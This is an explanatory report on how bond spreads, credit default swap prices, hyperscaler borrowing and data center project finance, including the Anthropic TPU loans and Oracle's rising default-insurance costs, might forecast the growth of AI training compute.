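# What Credit Markets and Data Center Debt Reveal About Future AI Compute

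## How borrowed money becomes AI training compute

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment those chips need. The largest ones cost tens of billions of dollars each. Large technology companies used to pay for theirs mostly with cash from their other businesses, but since 2025 they and many smaller firms have borrowed heavily to build faster. Investors can look up bond prices, rating agencies publish their opinions of borrowers, and loan agreements often set the dates by which a building must be ready. Because a data center takes a year or more to build, some of this information appears well before the computing power does, so forecasters can in principle use it to estimate how much compute AI companies will have one to three years ahead.

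### Who borrows, and in what form

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, by most counts, Oracle), and they borrow on the credit of the whole company. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are younger firms that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher provide the land, permits and power connection, then construct the building and rent it out. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable models, often borrow indirectly. They sign a long lease, and another company borrows against the rent.

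A bond is a loan that investors can trade among themselves until the borrower repays it. The credit spread is the extra yearly interest a borrower pays above government bonds of the same length, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A credit default swap (CDS) insures a lender against a borrower's default, and its yearly price is also in basis points. Credit ratings grade borrowers as investment grade (BBB- or higher) or high yield, also called "junk" (BB+ or lower). In project finance, lenders advance money to a company that owns a single project and are repaid from that project's income. That company is usually a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which exists only to hold one set of assets, contracts and debts. A backstop is a stronger company's promise to cover some payments if the borrower or tenant fails to pay. Private credit means loans that investment funds and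 insurers make directly, without a bank or a public bond market.

Hyperscaler bonds leave out much of the debt that funds AI infrastructure. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) put hyperscalers' bond issuance above $100 billion in 2025, mostly with maturities over five years. It also described "shadow borrowing", in which a special purpose vehicle (SPV) raises the debt, and the hyperscaler holds a minority stake and promises to rent the capacity for years. Most of this debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet.

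### From the loan to the training run

Anthropic's buildout is a useful example because *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, traces its debts deal by deal. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt funding the plan: $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and about $15.2 billion to build five data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of servers.

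Anthropic committed to rent the TPU racks for five years, and a special-purpose vehicle borrowed the money to buy them against that commitment. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, backstops $30 billion of the debt. The safest slice pays 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds. A $24 billion slice with Broadcom's support pays 5.75%, and the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%. Broadcom's support lowers the rate by at most the 2.75-point difference, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

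The next step is securing a site and power, though this often happens first. Large grid connections and their permits are scarce, and some developers already hold them, which is why Anthropic and its data center partner Fluidstack spread the work over several developers. Starting from nothing takes much longer. An earlier Epoch AI essay estimated a lead time of two to three years for a very large power plant.

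Construction comes next. In the Anthropic case, lenders supplied the construction money in advance, against rent that begins only on delivery. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at 2.1 years. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the fastest was a schedule that xAI had set for itself. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI assumes by default that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network will take 150 days, or longer if the cooling or power equipment has not arrived.

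When Epoch AI wrote its lead-time essay, buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year. Supply has since tightened. *英伟达电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2026 that growth would be much higher without supply limits. So a company can have the money and still wait for the chips. Lenders also plan around deliveries. They are releasing the Anthropic chip financing in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, with about $24 billion due to be released by summer 2027, so that the debt never gets far ahead of the delivery of the racks that secure it. Each stage pays for roughly 60 megawatts.

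The site also comes online in stages. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data centers, Epoch AI counted 20,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 110,000 at the end of May 2026, and expected 470,000 by the end of March 2027. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. A project's headline size is therefore a poor guide to the compute available in any given quarter.

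In the last step, the AI company divides the capacity among training new models, running existing ones for customers, and research. A training run can begin only after that, and it takes months.

The lag between borrowing and compute depends on what the loan finances. A construction loan that closes in December 2026 mostly finances capacity that will come online in 2028. A chip loan for a nearly finished building can add compute within a year.

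### What a gigawatt costs and what $10 billion buys

People quote costs per gigawatt of either server power or facility power, and confusing the two produces errors of about a third. Server power, also called IT power, covers the chips and their networking. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses and is about 1.3 times as large. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. That is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The Anthropic loans give a similar total of about $45 billion per gigawatt, with about $34 billion in chip debt and $11 billion in building debt, though this excludes whatever the developers paid from their own funds.

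Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated in June 2026 that data centers built with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip generation, cost $47.3 billion per gigawatt, up from about $40.5 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). Bernstein attributed much of the increase to memory prices. These figures are per gigawatt of facility power, of which the racks draw 78%, so the Vera Rubin figure is about $60 billion per gigawatt of server power. Huang's figure of $40 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin is well above Bernstein's $32 billion for the racks, but the two agree if Huang was counting server power, which seems likely.

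If $10 billion pays for everything from the land to the chips, it buys about 330 megawatts at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, gives a ratio of compute to power. Epoch AI expected it to pass a gigawatt of facility power in January 2026 and counted 690,000 H100e there in March. At that ratio, 330 megawatts would support about 230,000 H100e.

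With Vera Rubin, the same $10 billion buys about 210 megawatts, or about 750 racks. Bernstein's analysts put each rack at 2,520 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second). Nvidia rates an H100 at about 4 petaflops on the same measure, so a rack equals about 630 H100e and the $10 billion purchase about 470,000. Similarly, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater project to cost upwards of $100 billion and reach 5 million H100e, or about 500,000 per $10 billion.

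| | Chips in service in early 2026 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per gigawatt of facility power | about $30 billion | about $47 billion |
| Facility power for $10 billion | about 330 MW | about 210 MW |
| Compute for $10 billion | about 230,000 H100e | about 470,000 H100e |

A loan of a given size buys a third fewer megawatts but twice the compute if the borrower installs the newer chips. To estimate compute from a loan, a forecaster also needs to know which chips the borrower will install, and that often depends on when the building will be ready.

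### How forecasters usually project training compute

Most projections of frontier training compute, the number of calculations that go into the largest models, extend past trends without using financial data. Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the length of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of peak speed perform about 10^24 calculations.

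Epoch AI estimates that the number of calculations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Two years of fivefold growth would give a run of about 1.3 × 10^28 in 2027, and the interval gives a range of 0.8 to 1.8 × 10^28. Over five years, the high end of the range would be nearly eight times the low end. Estimating from physical inputs does not narrow the range much. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could supply enough chips for a single run of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 calculations in 2030.

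Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, and AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending, with better chips adding to it. Longer training runs have also contributed. Epoch AI found that training times grew about 1.4-fold a year and that runs beyond about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. After that, more of the growth has to come from additional chips.

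In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e if the trend held. At the prices above, the data center capacity for that one run would cost $50 billion to $110 billion. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives data and energy as examples of bottlenecks that might slow AI progress before 2030. By the autumn of 2026, money was arguably another possible bottleneck.

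### The point where cash runs out

In June 2026 Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published a comparison of operating cash flow and cash capital expenditure (capex) at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment, and cash capex is what it pays for buildings and equipment. Juniewicz used the companies' quarterly filings to total each measure across the five, excluding finance leases from capex because they commit a company to later payments but take little cash at signing. Juniewicz then fitted an exponential curve to each total from the second quarter of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026.

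The five companies' combined capex was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%. If those rates held, from around the third quarter of 2026 the companies together would spend more on construction and equipment than their businesses generated in cash. Oracle had already reached that point and Amazon was reaching it as Juniewicz wrote. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028.

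The date of the crossing depends slightly on how the cash flow curve is fitted. Changing the starting quarter puts it anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about one quarter. A more serious limitation is that the curve doesn't model why cash flow grows. If AI services begin to earn a great deal, cash flow will grow faster than 23%, and the gap will close without anyone cutting spending.

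The third-quarter filings supported the projection. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) lists each company's free cash flow, meaning operating cash flow minus capex: about -$33.5 billion at Amazon, -$9.1 billion at Alphabet, -$2.1 billion at Meta and +$18.6 billion at Microsoft. The total is about -$26 billion, excluding Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative first. Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than their trend lines projected, Meta by a full year. Some of this is noise, since a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a growing stock of unsold TPUs reduced Alphabet's figure, and Microsoft spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered some data center capacity late. Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter, so its figure may improve then, but its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was already -$42 billion.

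Spending was above trend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of capex in the quarter at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, up 84% in a year. Fitzgerald's table shows company guidance for 2026 rising from a little over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October.

Hyperscalers use outside money to fill the gap between their capex and their operating cash flow. According to asset-manager commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026), the five largest issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, enough to cover about a third of their capex, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. The Decoder reported that Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares. None of these companies is near distress. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and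 marketable securities. But S&P Global Ratings expects these five plus SpaceX, as a group, to run negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Further growth at the recent rate therefore depends on whether investors are willing to keep funding it.

Sources disagree about whether lenders are likely to refuse to finance AI compute. Epoch AI concluded from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because lenders had put up nearly $50 billion largely against a young company's future revenue. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the primary bottleneck. Both may be right about the borrowers they were describing. Broadcom and Google backed most of the payments to Anthropic's lenders, and a neocloud without such a partner may find it harder to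 borrow.

Epoch AI's lead-time essay took a third position, arguing that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and results, and that growth would slow because investors would put money in by stages and wait for returns at each one. At the time, OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put OpenAI's growth at threefold and Anthropic's at fourfold, so the predicted caution had not yet appeared in spending.

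Wider credit spreads have a small direct effect on the cost of AI compute. Epoch AI models the full cost of owning a data center with one gigawatt of servers at about $8.5 billion a year. If the owner borrowed the entire $44 billion construction cost and spreads then rose by 100 basis points, the extra interest would be at most $440 million a year, or about 5% of the yearly cost. The assumed life of the chips matters far more. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost is $7 billion if the chips last seven years and $13 billion if they last three. A wider spread will rarely stop a project through its cost alone, and is more useful as a sign that lenders are close to refusing loans or that there are doubts about whether tenants will pay.

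### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator changes before the thing being forecast and adds to what is already known about it. For AI compute, it has to improve on sources that already look some way ahead. Satellite images show a finished roof about five months before a data center begins operating. Company capex guidance covers the current year and, loosely, the next. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 to expect revenue growth of about 70% in its fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. A credit signal that changes six months before construction slows adds very little to these sources.

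An indicator also has to miss few slowdowns and give few false alarms, but a more sensitive trigger that catches more slowdowns also gives more false alarms. The rarer slowdowns are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose slowdowns come in one year out of ten, and an indicator catches 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 20% of calm years. Over a century, it would give 26 alarms, 8 of them correct. An alarm would therefore raise the estimated chance of a slowdown from 10% to about 31%.

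This works only if the forecaster defines "slowdown" in advance. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because the late deliveries left it short of finished buildings. A rule based on capex alone would wrongly count that cut as weakening. Compute can also keep rising while spending stays flat, as the Vera Rubin arithmetic suggests.

The hardest test for the credit signal is whether it improves a forecast based on other data. Let y be the growth in capacity over the coming year or two, x the forecast of y from chip orders, company guidance and satellite images, and s the credit signal. An analyst fits y = a + bx + cs to past data, fits it again without s, and compares the errors of the two fits on later data that neither used. If the errors are the same size, s is redundant, even if it tracks y well by itself. This is a real possibility because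 a hyperscaler that decides to build more will raise its guidance and sell more bonds in the same few months.

Analysts' forecasts of AI capex still have room to improve. The Next Web (2026), citing figures that Reuters compiled, reported that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The January forecast was too low by a third of the July figure, so an indicator that only warns of trouble would have made it worse.

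## Market prices: bond spreads and default insurance on AI borrowers

Companies update their spending plans once a quarter, but traders reprice corporate bonds and default insurance every day, so those prices should move first if lenders notice trouble in the AI buildout early. They had moved a lot by the end of 2026, though not always because of trouble. Companies that build more also borrow more, and heavy borrowing widens spreads by itself.

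### What investors charge AI borrowers

On November 5, 2026, investment-grade bonds from AI companies yielded about 148 basis points more than US Treasury bonds, compared with 77 for the rest of the investment-grade market, according to Bank of America figures in MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). Large technology companies used to pay less than the average borrower because they had little debt and a lot of cash.

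Hyperscaler bond spreads began to widen in September 2025. Between the start of that month and November 14, they rose by 48 basis points at Oracle, 15 at Meta and 10 at Alphabet, according to *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt*. Early in 2026, the asset manager Schroders put hyperscaler spreads more than 25 basis points above the overall market, the widest gap in ten years, according to The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026). In August, CTV News reported a spread of 89 basis points for technology companies as a whole, nine above the market. These measures cover different groups of bonds, so they show the direction of change better than its pace.

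The 71-basis-point gap in November overstates what investors charge for AI risk, partly because hyperscalers sell unusually long bonds. These companies account for about 4% of investment-grade debt but a third of new bonds of 30 years or more, according to BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026). Longer bonds pay wider spreads regardless of who issues them. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, it paid 98 basis points over Treasuries on the 30-year bonds and 110 on the 40-year bonds (Eufinger and Sakasai, *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, 2026).

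Oracle also pulls the average up. It had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's investment-grade index in July, according to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. That is about a fifth of the $576 billion of AI and data center bonds that JPMorgan counted a few weeks later, as reported in ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). If Oracle's bonds made up a fifth of BofA's group and had a spread of 300 basis points in early November, the other bonds' spreads averaged only about 110.

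A company selling new bonds usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds carry, a difference called the new-issue concession. Alphabet paid a concession of 10 to 15 basis points in August 2026, CTV News reported. Amazon's $25 billion sale of long-dated bonds priced at a spread of roughly 120 basis points over Treasuries, about twice what analysts thought it would have paid a year earlier. By contrast, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, quoted in Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), pointed to pharmaceutical and insurance deals that needed little or no concession.

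On a $25 billion bond sale, a 15-basis-point concession costs the borrower only $37.5 million a year, so concessions matter mainly as a rough measure of how full buyers' portfolios are.

### How much the companies borrow

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $20.1 billion of bonds in 2024, $93.3 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Their share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% to 6% and then 11% over those periods. Other counts are higher, probably because they include other currencies or a wider set of deals. Eufinger and Sakasai count $109 billion for 2025, about $90 billion of it in the last four months. Goldman Sachs had counted $296 billion for 2026 by November 5.

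Most forecasts of 2026 borrowing were too low. In November 2025 BofA expected about $100 billion. Goldman forecast $250 billion, which the companies passed with almost two months of the year left. JPMorgan's $300 billion forecast, which IFR's *Taking a position* (2025) reported in December 2025, was much closer, though it may cover more borrowers.

In September, Goldman forecast that hyperscalers would take on $420 billion of debt in 2027, and in November it raised the forecast to $440 billion. Analysts expect the five companies to spend $1.08 trillion on capex that year, so new debt would equal about 41% of it. Their 2025 bond sales equaled only 22% to 26% of that year's capex, depending on the count, so lenders would finance a much larger share of the buildout in 2027.

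Totals for all AI-related borrowing are larger. Morgan Stanley expected more than $570 billion worldwide in 2026, according to Baltimore Star's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*. BofA expects $685 billion in 2027, up about 31%, with nearly all of the increase coming from private credit. That is hard to reconcile with Goldman's forecast of a large rise in hyperscalers' own borrowing. If BofA is right, more of the money will come through loans that aren't traded daily, and public bond spreads will reflect less of what lenders think.

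### Oracle's default insurance

Oracle has weaker credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet and far more debt than its cash flow can support at the present rate of building, so traders watch the price of its credit default swaps (CDS) more closely than any other. Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost 36 basis points a year in June 2025, according to *Oracle Credit Fear Gauge Hits Highest Since 2009 on AI Bubble Fears*. By November 19 the price was 111 basis points (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Between those dates, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, and about 20 banks were arranging a loan of similar size for a New Mexico campus that Oracle will rent. The price reached 141 basis points on December 11, after a quarter in which Oracle spent far more cash than it earned.

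Oracle calmed investors for a while in February 2026. It announced that it would raise about $25 billion in equity as well as debt that year, then drew record demand for a $25 billion bond sale, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026). But on March 27 its CDS closed at 198 basis points, matching the peak that TechSpot gives for the 2008 financial crisis. It returned to that level in mid-July, after S&P Global Ratings had cut Oracle to one step above junk and the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 had unsettled technology investors. By late July it was 212, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

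The price of insuring Oracle's debt rose most steeply in the autumn. It was 371 basis points at the end of November, according to 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). On December 4 it rose 21 points to a record 384.87, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which condenses a Reuters story. The news that day was about OpenAI, which has a contract with Oracle worth more than $300 billion. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target.

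Oracle's bonds fell too. Those due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on December 4, almost the same as the 8.5% that lenders charge on the part of Anthropic's chip loan without Broadcom's support. If a builder borrows the full $44 billion for a gigawatt of servers, as in the earlier cost model, the rise of about 350 basis points since June 2025 would add about $1.5 billion a year, equal to about 18% of the yearly cost of owning the data center.

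Other AI borrowers have a much shorter CDS history. Traders began quoting liquid CDS on CoreWeave in late September 2025, on Meta in late October and on Nvidia in mid-November, according to IFR. Forecasters therefore have little more than a year of these prices to test against construction. SpaceX's CDS also reached a record in late November 2026, as Duprey (2026) notes in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record*.

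CoreWeave is an early example of how hard it is to tell whether default insurance prices anticipate data center delays. The spread on its five-year credit default swaps rose from below 350 basis points at the start of October 2025 to 505 on November 11, according to The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025). That day its shares fell 14% after it cut its revenue forecast because of expected data center delays. Some of the rise in the spread may have come from investors anticipating the delays, but AI shares and bonds were falling generally during those weeks.

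### From a price to a probability

Traders can use the price of a credit default swap (CDS) to estimate a company's chance of default. The buyer pays a yearly price s per dollar of debt insured, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the share of the debt that creditors don't recover. If R is the recovered share and h is the yearly default rate, the payments balance on average when s = h × (1 − R), so h = s / (1 − R).

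The usual assumption is that creditors recover 40% after a default and lose 60%. At 385 basis points, the yearly default rate h is 3.85% divided by 0.6, or about 6.4%. If that rate stays constant, the chance that Oracle gets through five years without defaulting is e^(−5 × 0.064), or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of default. The same calculation for earlier dates shows how far the price has moved.

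| Date | Five-year CDS price | Implied default rate per year | Implied chance of default over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 36 bp | 0.6% | 3% |
| December 11, 2025 | 141 bp | 2.4% | 11% |
| Late July 2026 | 212 bp | 3.5% | 16% |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 bp | 6.4% | 27% |

The implied chance of default depends somewhat on how much creditors are assumed to recover. *Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening* assumes 35%, which would put Oracle's implied chance of default at 26% in December 2026. Assuming a 20% recovery would lower that to 21%, because a seller who expects to lose more in each default needs fewer defaults to justify the same price. By IFR's figures, CDS prices in December 2025 implied a five-year default chance of 4% for Nvidia, 5% for Meta, 10% for Oracle and 48% for CoreWeave.

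These numbers are higher than the real chance of default, because sellers want to earn more than their expected losses. Suppose Oracle's true default rate is 3% a year. Insuring $10 million of its debt would then cost the seller $180,000 a year on average, but the contract pays $385,000. The other $205,000 compensates the seller for risk. Sellers want this extra money because Oracle would be most likely to default during a general collapse in AI investment, when their other holdings would probably be losing money too.

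This premium is hard to measure. According to Advisor Perspectives, the average US investment-grade spread was 78 basis points in September 2026, and the formula converts this to a default rate of 1.3% a year. Investment-grade companies have defaulted at about 0.1% a year over recent decades, so most of a safe borrower's spread compensates investors for something other than expected default losses. The premium is usually a smaller share of the spread for riskier borrowers. If it is half of Oracle's spread, the real chance of default over five years is about 15%.

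Five years is also the wrong period for a compute forecast. According to 信報財經新聞, the December news put little of Oracle's next twelve months of sales at risk but raised more doubts about its target of $225 billion for fiscal 2030. A five-year price combines the near-term and later risks. One-year contracts are closer to the period a forecaster cares about, and comparing them with five-year contracts shows roughly when investors expect the danger to come. Even if Oracle defaulted, the data centers already running would remain, and creditors would want someone to keep paying for them. The larger loss would be the capacity Oracle had not yet built or leased.

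### Why spreads widen

Many portfolio managers told Reuters in September 2026 that they did not expect hyperscalers to default, and were asking for more yield because the borrowing was so large and unpredictable. Neil Sutherland of Schroders said that for companies such as Amazon and Google, it was "not really a credit issue". JPMorgan took a similar view in August, estimating that hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of high-grade debt. It also noted that securitized data center debt (bonds backed by pools of data center assets) had held up better than the AI companies' corporate bonds.

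The best evidence for this view comes from cases where the spread moves while default risk stays the same. Amazon and Alphabet sell bonds in both dollars and euros, and the same company has to repay both. Their dollar bonds have done worse than their euro bonds, which the bond manager PIMCO, in Financial Investigator's *PIMCO* (2026), attributes largely to weakening demand in the dollar market. In February, Oracle reassured buyers about supply by announcing how much it would borrow in 2026. The next day, the spread on Meta's bonds narrowed by about three basis points, according to BofA analysts cited by Fortune (2026). Nothing about Meta's ability to repay had changed. Three basis points on one day could be noise, so the currency comparison is the stronger evidence.

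Other investors think the risk of not being repaid is rising. William Smith of AllianceBernstein argued in December 2025, as quoted in Treasury & Risk, that the repricing fitted "the view that risks are building". The hedge fund Altana Wealth bought Oracle CDS in October 2025 because of Oracle's growing debt and dependence on OpenAI, according to Wealth Professional's *Investors love the AI upside and pay up to guard the downside*. OpenAI accounted for most of Oracle's $523 billion in contracted future revenue at the time. By the end of November 2026, Oracle had $125.3 billion of debt and $288 billion of data center leases that had not yet started, and its management did not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028.

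Days with large price moves help to separate default risk from bond supply as explanations. Oracle's July record came after a downgrade and a rival model's release, and its December record came after disappointing news about OpenAI's revenue. None of this news was about bond supply, so default risk is the better explanation for Oracle, while supply is the better one for Amazon and Alphabet. The two explanations also overlap. Colby Stilson of Brown Advisory told Reuters that the firm was being selective about hyperscaler debt because of the coming supply and because it could not see what return the spending would earn.

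A wider spread can signal either more or less future compute, depending on the cause. If Amazon's spread widens because it is selling record amounts of bonds, it is probably also building more. If Oracle's widens because investors doubt that OpenAI can pay its rent, less construction is likely in two or three years. After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, MarketWatch reported that some investors thought slower data center construction would help existing AI bonds because companies would need to borrow less. In that case, spreads would narrow and there would be less compute.

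Lease commitments are ambiguous in the same way. In May, PIMCO (2026) counted $822 billion of leases that hyperscalers had signed but not yet put on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February. To a lender, these leases are future debts that make repayment less certain, but they also show that other companies have agreed to provide a great deal of capacity.

Limits on how much of one company's debt a fund may hold can also widen spreads. Many pension funds and insurers cap each issuer at about 2% to 3% of their assets, a portfolio manager at Capital Group told CTV News. AI companies made up 5.14% of the investment-grade index in late October 2026, up from 2.73% at the start of 2025, and a few companies account for most of that share. A fund at its cap cannot buy more even if the yield is attractive, so demand could drop suddenly after a long period in which each deal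 cost borrowers only slightly more than the last.

BNY's analysts saw no immediate cause for alarm in August but worried about who would buy in a sell-off. American insurers and asset managers had added to their holdings of investment-grade bonds during the year, while foreign holdings had fallen slightly. Whether or not AI is doing well, a company that reaches the limits of its usual buyers has to find other lenders or build less computing capacity. The spread on existing bonds may not show this problem clearly, because a market can close to new deals, as the junk-bond market did for a time in autumn 2026.

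The price of Oracle's CDS also rises when investors use it to insure against a fall in AI generally. About $5 billion of it traded in the seven weeks to November 14, 2025, compared with a little over $200 million a year earlier. By early December, $14.1 billion of CDS was outstanding on Oracle, against $915 million on Alphabet and $627 million on Meta, which made Oracle's by far the easiest to trade. Most investors who bought it to insure against a fall in AI did not expect Oracle to default. Someone who insured $10 million of Oracle's debt at 111 basis points a year in November 2025 could have sold that protection in December 2026 for a profit of roughly $900,000, assuming that four-year protection cost about the same as five-year.

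S&P Global's March 2026 analysis *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* discusses an unnamed "Company A" that closely resembles Oracle. Insuring the company's debt against default cost about 164 basis points, compared with an average of 68 for similarly rated technology companies. S&P Global attributed the gap partly to the company's growing debt and partly to investors using its default swaps to bet on the whole sector.

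Banks with construction loans linked to Oracle have also bought CDS on the company to protect themselves, so each new loan can raise the CDS price while funding more compute. Hedging cannot explain the whole rise, since Oracle's bonds also fell sharply, although traders who exploit price differences between the two markets pass some of the effect of hedging on to bond prices.

Every company's spread moves with the general price of risk. When investors become nervous about the economy, AI borrowers pay more even if nothing about AI has changed. This did not happen in 2026. The average US investment-grade spread in September was within a few basis points of its lowest level in 25 years, and the OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* describes spreads around the world as near historical lows. Subtracting the spread on the rest of the market, as in the comparison of 148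 with 77, removes most of the effect of these market-wide changes.

Low spreads may also understate the risk. In June, Goldman Sachs (2026) argued that buyers of hyperscaler bonds were focusing on the total yield of almost 6%, which came mostly from high government bond yields, and giving little attention to credit risk. If government yields fall, these buyers might demand a wider spread even if they have learned nothing new about AI.

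### Private lenders and shareholders

Private lenders did not charge AI companies extra, at least up to the end of 2025. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, compares private credit loans to AI companies with loans to other borrowers. The AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark rate, and the others paid 6.1. AI loans were nearly twice as large on average, at $169 million, but about as likely to have collateral and almost the same length. The difference in spread remained statistically insignificant after controlling for loan terms and the borrowers' location and age.

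Share prices, by contrast, made sense only if AI companies went on to earn very high profits. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that lenders may be underestimating the risk of AI investments, or shareholders may be overestimating the profits. If lenders are wrong, they will charge more or lend less once losses appear, and companies that depend on borrowing, such as neoclouds, will have to slow down first. If shareholders are wrong, falling share prices will make it harder to raise equity, and hyperscalers will have to borrow more or cut their plans.

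Both groups could also be right, because lenders and shareholders are paid differently. Suppose two companies each owe $100 million. Next year, the first has a 50% chance of being worth $400 million, a 40% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of being worth $40 million. The second has a 90% chance of being worth $150 million and a 10% chance of being worth $40 million. Lenders to either company face the same 10% chance of losing $60 million, so they should charge both about the same. After the debt is repaid, shareholders can expect an average of $154 million from the first company and $45 million from the second. A company can therefore have a high share price and an ordinary loan spread when its possible gains are unusually large and its chance of failure is average.

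The comparison is of little use for judging the largest data centers. Aldasoro and colleagues used PitchBook's categories for artificial intelligence, big data and cloud technology, and the average loan was $169 million, so most of the borrowers are probably much smaller than the companies building gigawatt campuses. Investors also changed their minds about some AI companies during 2026. By the end of November, Oracle's shares had fallen 47% since January, and the cost of insuring its debt had risen to record levels.

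## Statistical studies: do credit spreads predict investment?

Over decades of research on whole economies and on hundreds of companies, economists have found that bond prices predict investment, often better than share prices do. They have also found that very cheap credit tends to come before a slowdown, so a narrow spread is not always a good sign. Nearly all of this research covers the years before the AI buildout, so a compute forecaster has to judge how much of it applies to a handful of very large borrowers.

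### Bond prices and share prices

The economist James Tobin argued in 1969 that investment should depend on q, the market value of a company's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If q is 1.2, a dollar spent on new equipment creates $1.20 of value, so the company should build. But building fast costs extra. Let i be investment as a share of the existing capital stock, and let (γ/2)i² be the extra cost per dollar of that stock. The company's gain per dollar is (q − 1)i − (γ/2)i², which is largest when i = (q − 1)/γ.

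Economists usually calculate q from share prices, but this version explains investment poorly. Share prices swing much more than investment does, so the equation fits only with a very large γ, which would mean that companies face enormous costs when they build quickly.

Philippon (2009), in *The Bond Market's q*, calculated q from bond prices instead. The spread on a risky bond depends on the value of the company's assets, because lenders are repaid in full if the assets are worth more than the debts and otherwise share whatever the assets are worth. Philippon inferred that value from spreads, allowing for how much companies owed and how much their value fluctuated. In aggregate US data, this q fitted investment six times better than the usual one, and it implied that building quickly cost less than a tenth as much. Cash flow often helps to explain investment even after accounting for the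 usual q, but it added nothing once Philippon used bond q.

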